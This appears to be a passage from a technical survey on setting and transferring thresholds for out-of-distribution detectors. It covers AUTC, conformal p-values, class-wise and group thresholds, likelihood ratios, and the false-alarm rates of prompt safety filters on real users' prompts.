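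A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every familiar input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a random one has 0.5. Unlike AUROC, AUTC improves as the gap between the two groups' scores widens, and a wider gap leaves more room for a threshold that is slightly off.

AUTC does not detect the clash between sets A and B, however. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the acceptance curve equals 1 minus the average score of the OOD inputs. For the MSP, this gives

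AUTC = (1 − (average MSP of familiar inputs − average MSP of OOD inputs)) / 2.

AUTC depends only on the gap between the average scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Set A has an AUTC of 45% and set B of 40%, and pooling them gives the plain average, 42.5%, with no penalty for their different score levels. The separate areas, which the paper also recommends reporting, are more informative here. The area under the false-alarm curve is 5% for set A and 30% for set B, so one threshold will treat their familiar inputs very differently.

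The paper notes other limits. AUTC weights both kinds of error equally, and stretching the scores changes it even if their order stays the same. It can also conflict with calibration, since scores close to 0 and 1 improve it even for inputs whose origin is uncertain.

*Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2023) defines a measure for image retrieval that is closer to what a shared threshold requires. Its operating-point inconsistency score measures how much a system's performance at the same threshold varies between classes, over a chosen range of thresholds. The paper reports that high accuracy does not guarantee low inconsistency.

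### Tests of threshold transfer

A threshold transfers if it keeps its intended error rate on a dataset other than the one it was set on. Even on the same dataset, the error rate can change if some classes become more common. If a threshold flags 2% of familiar foxes and 10% of familiar deer, the false-alarm rate is 6% when the two are equally common and 8.4% when deer make up 80% of the photos. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) simulated such label shifts by resampling test images 1,000 times with random class frequencies, and found that the false-alarm rate from a single threshold varied widely.

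Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) ran an early test on text in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*. They studied intent detection, in which a dialog system sorts requests into known types and must notice requests of a new type. On seven datasets, they chose the threshold using the same validation data they had used to tune the classifier, then applied it to test data from the same source. These are the results on CLINC, which has 150 known types. Accuracy counts a request of a new type as correct if the system flags it.

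| Score | AUROC, test | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, test | Accuracy, test, with separate threshold data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.5% | 95.4% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Energy | 97.0% | 95.8% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.6% | 97.0% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 97.4% | 97.0% | 52.3% | 91.8% |

The distance scores had the best AUROCs but the least reliable thresholds. On a dataset of banking questions, accuracy with the Mahalanobis score fell from 96.6% to 44.3%. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation examples, which made them look more typical than new requests of the same types. The threshold for cosine similarity may be unreliable for a simpler reason. Cosine similarity compares each request with the validation examples, so a validation example can match itself.

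The last column shows the results of holding out a third of the familiar validation examples and using them only to set the threshold. This fixed most of the problem, so the failure came mainly from how the thresholds had been set. The thresholds for the MSP and energy held fairly well even without this change.

*SECURE-AI* reports the same mistake in cough detection. The Mahalanobis score measured distance from examples in the validation set, which was also used to set the threshold. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% on the validation set to 34.3% on the test set because the threshold rejected many real coughs. The AUROC was 0.86.

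Thresholds carry over between some different datasets but not others. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tested thresholds for detecting wrong detections by a system that finds objects with laser scanners. One uncertainty measure took lower values on the driving dataset KITTI than on nuScenes, so a threshold from nuScenes was too high for KITTI. The paper kept the raw threshold because rescaling each dataset separately would have hidden the shift. By contrast, *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that thresholds for judging whether single claims are factual carried over well between two datasets, with losses of at most 0.028 compared with a threshold fitted on the target dataset. Thresholds did not carry over between scoring methods on the same dataset.

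A larger test concerns safety filters, which screen the prompts that people send to a language model. A filter's false alarms are harmless prompts that it flags. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the threshold of five filters so that each flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. Most of the filters read signals inside the language model, so the researchers repeated the test with four models. The false-alarm rates on ToxicChat were:

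| Filter | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK, which compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts but flagged 11.6% to 27.2%. With Mistral, it would flag about 2,700 of 10,000 harmless prompts instead of the intended 500.

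The small number of calibration prompts could have caused some of this. Allowing a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts leaves only ten above the threshold, so a few unusual prompts can shift the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that, and most cases stayed above the bound after a correction for multiple comparisons.

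Setting MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat prompts gave lower false-alarm rates on other ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly threshold did, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered, and their number did not explain the gap. With Llama-2, MTK's false-alarm rate on held-out Dolly prompts stayed close to 5%, which is further evidence that the threshold was not badly estimated.

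Results were similar on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, where the Dolly thresholds exceeded the 5% budget in 19 of 20 combinations of filter and model. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts worked better on the other than the Dolly thresholds did, though not perfectly.

For MTK and the linear probe, part of the explanation is that Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless reference prompts. New Dolly prompts resembled these and got lower scores than real users' prompts, which put the threshold too low. Something similar went wrong with the distance scores in intent detection. The reference prompts can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity doesn't use them and still exceeded its budget with all four models.

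### Whether calibration makes scores comparable

If a score is calibrated on two datasets, 0.8 means an 80% chance of a correct label on both, so one might argue that calibrated scores are comparable by definition.

The objection holds for the chance that a prediction is correct, and this is very useful. If a user accepts only predictions with a calibrated confidence of at least 0.8, at least 80% of the accepted predictions are correct on average, on either dataset. The score also stays calibrated when the datasets are pooled. Sets A and B could not arise if the scores were calibrated on all their inputs, because inputs from new classes would then score 0.

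Even when scores are calibrated on two datasets, their order and error rates can differ. The scores in Oak Wood and Beech Wood are perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.8 gives 90% accuracy among the accepted photos in both. But it wrongly flags 40% of the correctly labeled photos in Oak Wood and 86% in Beech Wood. Any other threshold between 0.6 and 0.9 gives the same percentages. Calibration is therefore enough here for someone who has promised users a certain accuracy, but not for someone with a limited budget for checking flagged photos.

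The objection also assumes that the scores are calibrated on each dataset. A temperature fitted on one dataset does not provide this when the mix of easy and hard inputs changes. Even a calibrated score gives the probability that the label is correct, not the probability that the input is in-distribution.

A score calibrated to give the probability that an input is in-distribution would have to change with the share of out-of-distribution inputs in the dataset. Suppose a photo's features are four times as common among in-distribution photos as among out-of-distribution ones. In a dataset where half the photos are out-of-distribution, the photo has an 80% chance of being in-distribution. If only 10% are out-of-distribution, the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, a chance of 97%. Both probabilities are correct, but a threshold of 0.9 would flag the photo in the first dataset and accept it in the second.

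Recalibration can even make a working threshold fail. At a threshold of 0.8, the raw scores in Birch Wood give the same 40% false-alarm rate as in Oak Wood. Birch Wood photos that score 0.9 are labeled correctly 75% of the time, and those that score 0.6 are labeled correctly 33% of the time, so recalibration would change these scores to 0.75 and 0.33. The threshold would then flag every photo. Lowering it to 0.7 would restore the 40% rate in both woods, but the owner could learn this only by checking how correctly labeled photos score in each.

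## Anchoring scores to a reference sample

A shared threshold fails on sets A and B because familiar inputs score 0.95 in one set and 0.70 in the other. Anchoring means reading a raw score relative to reference material that the user already understands, such as a sample of ordinary photos from the same camera. The simplest version is

anchored score = s − (average score of familiar reference inputs).

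Familiar inputs now score 0 in both sets, while foreign inputs score −0.10 in set A and −0.20 in set B. A single cut at −0.05 separates the two groups in both sets, and the pooled AUROC rises from 75% to 100%. To anchor the scores this way, the user has to know which set each input comes from and have familiar examples from each set.

### Averages, spreads and quantiles

Real scores vary within each set. If familiar scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 in set A and 0.10 in set B, a drop of 0.05 is extraordinary in A and routine in B. Centring and scaling allows for this:

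z = (s − m) / d,

where m is the average of the reference scores and d their standard deviation. The drop of 0.05 becomes −5 in set A and −0.5 in set B.

Anchoring keeps the order of scores within a dataset, so it can't correct a poor ranking of that dataset's inputs. It changes only how scores from different datasets compare.

The same z can still give different false-alarm rates if the score distributions differ in shape. A cut at −1.645 flags 5% of familiar inputs if their scores follow a bell curve, 2.5% if the scores are spread evenly over a range, and 7.1% if they cluster just below an upper limit with an exponential tail beneath it. The MSP can't exceed 1, so its distribution often looks more like this last shape.

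A quantile threshold requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The user sorts the reference scores and sets the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. In Pine Wood, where every score is 0.3 lower than in Oak Wood, this gives a threshold 0.3 lower and the same false-alarm rate. However, estimating a quantile takes more data than estimating an average. Twenty scores give a usable average, but their 5% quantile depends on the lowest one or two.

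A threshold set at a quantile of the reference sample's scores controls the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, but not the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted. For ODIN, the share accepted was far higher on SVHN than on TinyImageNet.

### Conformal p-values

Conformal inference turns the comparison with a reference sample into a p-value, a measure of how unusual a score is among familiar ones. With n reference scores, a new input with score s gets

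p = (1 + number of reference scores at or below s) / (n + 1).

Suppose the owner of the wildlife camera has 199 reference scores, and 9 of them are at or below the score of a new photo. The new photo's p-value is then (1 + 9) / 200 = 0.05. The reference photos must be separate from the training photos, because a classifier tends to be too confident on the photos it was trained on.

Flagging every input with p ≤ 0.05 wrongly flags at most 5% of familiar inputs. This guarantee requires only that the 199 reference inputs and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one source are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 10/200 chance of being among the lowest ten. Ties can only raise the p-value. The guarantee does not depend on the classifier, so it would hold even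 for random scores, although they would not help detect unfamiliar inputs.

*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower limit as well. For scores without ties, the false-alarm rate at a cut-off β lies between

⌊β(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) and β,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. At β = 0.05, both limits are 5% for 199 reference scores. For 50 scores, the lower limit is 3.9%. With only 10 scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so the test never flags anything.

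The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over possible reference samples. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this may be too weak for someone who uses one sample for years. With a 5% target and 199 reference scores, the actual rate varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily be 3% or 7%. With 1,999 scores, the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference samples, such as 95%.

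A p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean that the input has a 5% chance of being familiar. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photos show badgers, which are unfamiliar, and the other 990 are familiar. If the rule p ≤ 0.05 flags all ten badger photos, it also flags about 50 familiar ones, so about five in six flagged photos are familiar.

### Few foreign inputs among many

Someone who has to check every flagged photo may care more about the proportion of flagged photos that are false alarms than about the false-alarm rate. The expected value of this proportion is the false discovery rate, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps at or below a chosen level α. The procedure sorts the p-values of m new inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the first k inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this works for conformal p-values, even though they all depend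 on the same reference sample.

The procedure may find few foreign inputs, or none. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider 1,000 reference scores, 1,000 new inputs and a 10% limit on false discoveries. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. To flag k inputs, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k/10,000, so the procedure flags either at least ten inputs or none. If ten inputs are foreign and all score lower than every reference input, it finds all ten. If only five are foreign, it finds 3.1% of them on average, however good the score. With 1,999 reference scores, it finds all five if they score lower than every reference input.

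AUROC is a poor guide to how many foreign inputs the procedure will find. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores, each with an AUROC of 90%, and made 50 of the 1,000 new inputs foreign. The procedure found 49.5% of the foreign inputs with one score and 0.02% with the other. The better score gave many foreign inputs extremely low values, while the other gave most of them moderately low ones.

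The stronger guarantee for individual reference samples means detecting far fewer foreign inputs when reference data are scarce. In another simulation with 1,000 reference scores, ordinary p-values detected 56% of foreign inputs, but the false discovery rate exceeded its limit for 31% of reference samples. One of Bates and colleagues' adjustments, set to hold for 90% of samples, detected only 0.1% of foreign inputs. With 5,000 reference scores, ordinary p-values detected 61% and adjusted ones 48%.

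The p-value is comparable between datasets, but the decision is not, because it can also depend on the rest of the batch. In one test, the procedure flagged a single foreign input 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250, although its score and p-value were the same.

### Thresholds for each class

A reference sample may mix classes with different score levels, so the false-alarm rate of a single threshold depends on how common each class is. A separate threshold for each class, set to flag 5% of that class, would keep the overall rate at 5% for any mix of classes.

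*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes setting a separate threshold for each class. Because the true class is unknown at test time, the method uses the threshold for the predicted class. This protects only approximately against label shift, since a change in class frequencies also changes which animals the classifier mistakes for foxes.

These are the results for the maximum logit, with thresholds intended to flag 5% of familiar inputs. The first two numeric columns show the false-alarm rate for the worst predicted class.

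| Training data | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, class thresholds | OOD accepted, one threshold | OOD accepted, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.8% | 5.1% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 24.1% | 6.7% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 6.1% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 27.1% | 10.0% | 57% | 65% |

Setting a separate threshold for each class made false alarms much more even across classes, usually with a small drop in detection. On ImageNet the drop was eight points. A class whose familiar photos score low gets a low threshold, so foreign inputs assigned to that class pass more easily.

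The acceptance rates are probably less even across classes than they appear. With a separate threshold for each class, 94.9% to 95.0% of the CIFAR-10 photos in every class were accepted. With 1,000 new test photos per class, the rates would vary by about 0.7 points by chance. This suggests that the thresholds were tested on the same photos used to set them. According to the paper, a class with very few examples can't support a meaningful threshold.

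### Group thresholds for language models

Groups can also reflect the subject or difficulty of a question. Salem, Pontes and colleagues tested thresholds for such groups in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (July 2026). The model answers a multiple-choice question if it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. Their confidence score was equivalent to the MSP over the answer options. The goal was an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions. This target differs from a fixed false-alarm rate and requires labeled examples.

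For each candidate threshold, they calculated an upper bound on the true error rate from the errors in a calibration sample, with 95% confidence. They then chose the threshold that answered the most questions with a bound of at most 10%. If the model makes no errors in n answers, the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which first falls below 10% at n = 29. A group with fewer answered examples can't get a threshold at all.

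The main test used ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. The calibration sample contained equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, while half of the test questions were hard. Salem and colleagues repeated the test with 500 random splits of the data. The table shows how often the error rate exceeded 10%. Difficulty is based on the model's own confidence in the first pair of columns and on another model's confidence in the second.

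| Model | One threshold, own difficulty | Group thresholds, own difficulty | One threshold, other model's difficulty | Group thresholds, other model's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

Grouping questions by the same score that the threshold uses is partly circular. The second pair of columns avoids this circularity, and the single threshold still failed there in about a third of trials. Group thresholds did much better, but for Gemma their failures still exceeded the intended limit of 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to confidence scores that rank Gemma's answers poorly.

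They also developed a hierarchical version with a joint guarantee for all groups. It first tries the threshold for a question's difficulty group, then falls back on broader ones. On ordinary data, with no change in the mix, it never exceeded the error limit in 500 trials with Qwen or Llama. But the share of questions answered fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama, and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma.

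Much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened a single threshold until the model answered the same share of questions as it did under the hierarchical method, the single threshold protected the worst-served group about as well in five of six comparisons. The groups were bands of the same confidence score, so separate thresholds for them may have amounted to one stricter threshold. However, the single threshold had to be matched to a safe answer rate that the hierarchical method had found without such a reference.

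The method was of little use on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions. Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56% of the questions, and with the method they answered essentially none. Llama answered about 2.7%, and the error rate in its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points on average.

Even without any shift, the single threshold on ARC-Challenge exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the intended rate. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration sample. Searching for the most permissive threshold that passes may also contribute, because a threshold can pass by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that a related search rule can exceed its target error rate even when calibration and test data come from the same source. As a remedy,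 they start from a threshold certified on separate data and search only a limited distance beyond it.

### Densities and likelihood ratios

Another approach is to model the inputs themselves. A generative model trained on familiar photos estimates their probability density p(x), and it may seem natural to flag photos with low density. Li and colleagues explain why this can fail. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign are

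P(foreign | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)] · [P(foreign) / P(familiar)].

The density of familiar inputs is only one part of the ratio. A photo that is rare among familiar photos may be even rarer among foreign ones.

In the simplest example, inputs are single numbers. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0, and foreign inputs follow one of the same width centered on 2. The correct density for familiar inputs ranks inputs by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. It ranks an input at −3 as very unfamiliar, although foreign inputs almost never fall there. The ratio of the two densities ranks inputs from left to right and reaches 92.1%. A badly wrong model of the familiar inputs, centered far to the left, would do almost as well as the ratio.

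Li and colleagues found the same conflict in features from an ImageNet network. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. As they did, the model fit familiar photos less and less well, but detection steadily improved.

A density also depends on how the data are encoded. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere in that range. If a file stores the square of brightness instead, the density is highest for dark photos. This changes how the photos rank by density, even though they contain the same information. A ratio of two densities stays the same because the new encoding multiplies both by the same factor.

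The likelihood ratio puts this into practice by comparing the familiar model with a background model, trained on broader or deliberately altered data:

score = log p_familiar(x) − log p_background(x).

Suppose the familiar model gives a log-density of −960 to a photo of a fox in a detailed forest and −590 to one of a badger on plain snow. The badger photo has the higher density because plain snow is easy to predict. If the background model gives −980 and −580, the likelihood ratio scores are 20 and −10, so the fox now ranks as more familiar. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* credits Ren and colleagues with reducing the density problem this way, by separating an image's background from its meaningful content.

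The background model is an assumption about what out-of-distribution inputs look like. If the assumption is accurate and the user knows how common such inputs are, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into the probability that an input is out-of-distribution. With a poor background model, the ratio may be no better than the density at detecting these inputs.

### Content-free prompts and speaker cohorts

A language model may favor one answer because of how a prompt is worded. A content-free prompt measures this preference by keeping the instructions and replacing the actual input with something empty, such as "N/A". The user then divides each answer's probability by its probability under the empty prompt and rescales the results to sum to one:

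q_i = (p_i / c_i) / Σ (p_k / c_k),

where p_i is the probability of answer i for the real input, c_i its probability for the empty one, and the sum runs over all answers.

Suppose a model that classifies movie reviews gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 for "N/A" and 0.6 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.39 and 0.61, so the predicted answer changes to "negative". This adjustment makes answers more comparable between prompts if "N/A" is neutral and the model's preference for "positive" multiplies the probabilities by the same factors for every review. It doesn't ensure that an answer with a probability of 0.61 is right 61% of the time.

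Speaker verification, which checks whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be, often uses foreign material as the anchor. Some voices resemble many others, so a high match score means less for them. Cohort normalization compares the speaker's stored voice profile with recordings of a cohort of other people and calculates

z = (s − m_cohort) / d_cohort,

using the average and standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a recording matches Ann's profile with a score of 6, and other people's recordings average 2 against it, with a standard deviation of 2. The normalized score is 2. If a recording also scores 6 against Ben's profile, but the cohort averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the normalized score is only 1. A related version compares the new recording with the cohort's profiles, which corrects for the recording's own sound quality.

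Because the cohort consists of impostors, anchoring scores to it helps even out how often the system accepts the wrong person. Anchoring to a familiar reference sample instead controls how often the system rejects the right person. Camera owners can rarely use a foreign cohort, because they can't collect examples of every new animal in advance.

### What each anchor restores

| Anchor | Material needed | What it can restore |
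|---|---|---|
| Reference average and spread | Familiar inputs from each domain | Order between domains; false-alarm rate if the distributions have the same shape |
| Quantile or conformal p-value | A larger sample of the same kind | False-alarm rate |
| Class thresholds | Familiar inputs of each class | False-alarm rate when class frequencies change |
| Group thresholds on labeled answers | Labeled examples from each group | Error rate among accepted answers |
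| Likelihood ratio | A model of the background | Order; probability if foreign inputs resemble the background and their share is known |
| Content-free prompt | A neutral input | Order of answers between prompts |
| Speaker cohort | Recordings of other people | Order between speakers; false-acceptance rate if the distributions have the same shape |
| Temperature fitted in the new domain | Labeled inputs from that domain | Probability that a label is right, as an average at each score |

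Unlabeled reference scores can't give the probability that a prediction is correct. In Birch Wood, a threshold set at a quantile of those scores would give the intended false-alarm rate, but it wouldn't show that the classifier correctly labels only 75% of photos with a score of 0.9.

### A batch that contains only a new class

When no reference sample is available, an incoming batch can serve as its own reference only if most of it is familiar. Suppose every photo in a batch from set B is foreign and scores 0.50. Subtracting the batch's own average gives 0 for every photo, so a cut at −0.05 accepts them all. Subtracting the stored average of 0.70 would give −0.20 for every photo, and the same cut would flag them all.

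Anchoring to the batch average can fail even when only part of the batch is foreign. If a share f of the batch is foreign, the average is 0.70 − 0.20f, and foreign photos get an anchored score of −0.20(1 − f). They pass the cut once f reaches 75%. Using a quantile of the batch as the cut is no safer, because it flags the lowest-scoring 5% of photos whether the batch contains no badgers or only badgers.

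A fixed reference sample makes it possible to test the batch as a whole. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but conformal p-values from one reference sample are not, because an unusually high-scoring reference sample lowers all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that with three new inputs for every reference score, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time in large samples. A stricter critical value corrects this.

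The DART detector of Lee and colleagues updates its averages for familiar and foreign inputs from incoming batches. At each step, it splits the scores into two groups at the point that separates them most strongly, even if the inputs are all familiar or all foreign. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilize the averages, but with a good start, the method remained reliable when only 1% of inputs were foreign.

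The two averages can also change places. Under one kind of image noise, detection collapsed because the average for familiar images had moved toward the foreign ones. DART therefore periodically compares its averages with images that have a high MSP and swaps them if necessary, so its moving anchor still depends on the MSP to identify the familiar group.

### Harder inputs and foreign inputs with the same scores

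It is impossible to tell from the scores alone why they dropped. Suppose two woods each produce 1,000 photos, of which 500 score 0.9 and 500 score 0.5. In the first wood, the low scores belong to known animals at dusk, which the classifier labels correctly. In the second, they belong to badgers, which the classifier wasn't trained on. Because the two sets of scores are identical, any rule that uses only the scores must treat the woods alike. Flagging the low scores would wrongly flag half the photos from the first wood, while accepting them would miss every badger in the second.

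In real data, familiar and new inputs can have overlapping scores. Li and colleagues examined ImageNet photos that have several valid labels. These photos show familiar classes, but their scores look much like those of photos from new classes. Collecting more unlabeled scores doesn't help separate the two groups. To do that, the user needs labels for some of the photos or information that the score leaves out.

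A reference sample collected without checking may contain foreign inputs. If 10% of the sample is foreign and those inputs score lowest, a threshold set at the 5% quantile falls in the middle of the foreign scores. The false-alarm rate on familiar inputs is then zero, but only because the threshold is so low that the detector also accepts half of the foreign inputs.

### Anchors that go out of date

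A reference sample represents only the domain in which the user collected it. If the camera moves or its lens gets dirty, new inputs are no longer exchangeable with the reference sample, and the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Importance weighting of the reference scores can help if every kind of new input also occurs in the reference sample, but Hennhöfer and Preisach note that an input with a large weight then can't get a very small p-value.

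Lee and colleagues' tests on corrupted photos show that scores anchored to a reference sample can fail badly when the sample no longer matches the inputs. ViM, which combines logits with a comparison to the main directions of the training features, had an AUROC of 87.6% on clean ImageNet tests and 30.3% on corrupted ones. The AUROC of distance to the nearest training examples fell from 75.9% to 37.8%. SCALE, which stores no training statistics, fell only from 87.0% to 78.1%.

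The pattern was weaker with CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset. ViM's AUROC fell from 75.6% to 62.9%, and the MSP's fell similarly, from 75.3% to 61.6%. OODD had the highest AUROC on corrupted images, 83.6%. It keeps a fixed reference for familiar images and updates only its examples of foreign ones. DART, which updates both, reached 77.7%. A fixed reference can therefore still be useful under corruption, depending on the network and data.

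A new prompt alone can make a language model's old threshold unreliable. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen to reason before answering, the old threshold gave an error rate of 20.3%, twice the limit. Setting a new threshold on examples with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. With Llama and Gemma, the old threshold was too strict, so it was hard to predict whether a new prompt would make a threshold too strict or too lenient.

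When the target is an error rate among answered questions, updating the reference sample requires new labeled data. Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, and Llama answered 28.8% of the questions while the other two models answered none. When they set thresholds using only labeled ARC-Challenge questions, Llama answered none with 25 examples, 27.7% with 50 and 70.4% with 500, which was about as many as with the full calibration sample.
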